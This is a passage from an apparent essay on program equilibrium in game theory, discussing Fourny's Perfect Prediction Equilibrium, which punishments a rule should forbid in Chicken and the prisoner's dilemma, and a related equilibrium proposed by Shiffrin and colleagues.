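Even with suitable programs, players would need a reason to obey the rule. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium under Tennenholtz's definition. A computer could reject any program that uses a forbidden punishment, but it would have to carry out Fourny's elimination to determine which punishments to forbid. It could then play the PTE itself without using the programs.

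Whether players would accept the rule voluntarily depends on the punishment. In Chicken, the rule forbids a driver's program from crashing in response to a deviation. A driver who knew about the deviation would rather swerve, so she has a reason to follow the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule forbids the column player's program from defecting when the row player cooperates. Defecting would then give her 3, her highest payoff, so if she knew that he was cooperating, she would want to break the rule.

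Fourny excludes that punishment on the grounds that the row player would have been irrational to cooperate alone if he had known the outcome. This is a reason to think the situation could not arise, but it doesn't justify having the column player's program behave differently if it did. In the program game the situation can arise, because the row player can submit a program that always cooperates.

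Fourny discusses an equilibrium that Shiffrin and colleagues proposed for games in which players move in turn. Players can still consider outcomes they eliminated in earlier rounds as possible results of a deviation. This equilibrium gives the same answer as the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium in many games but not all. Fourny attributes the difference to a fundamental disagreement about assumptions, so a program game that follows his levels would have to make his assumptions.
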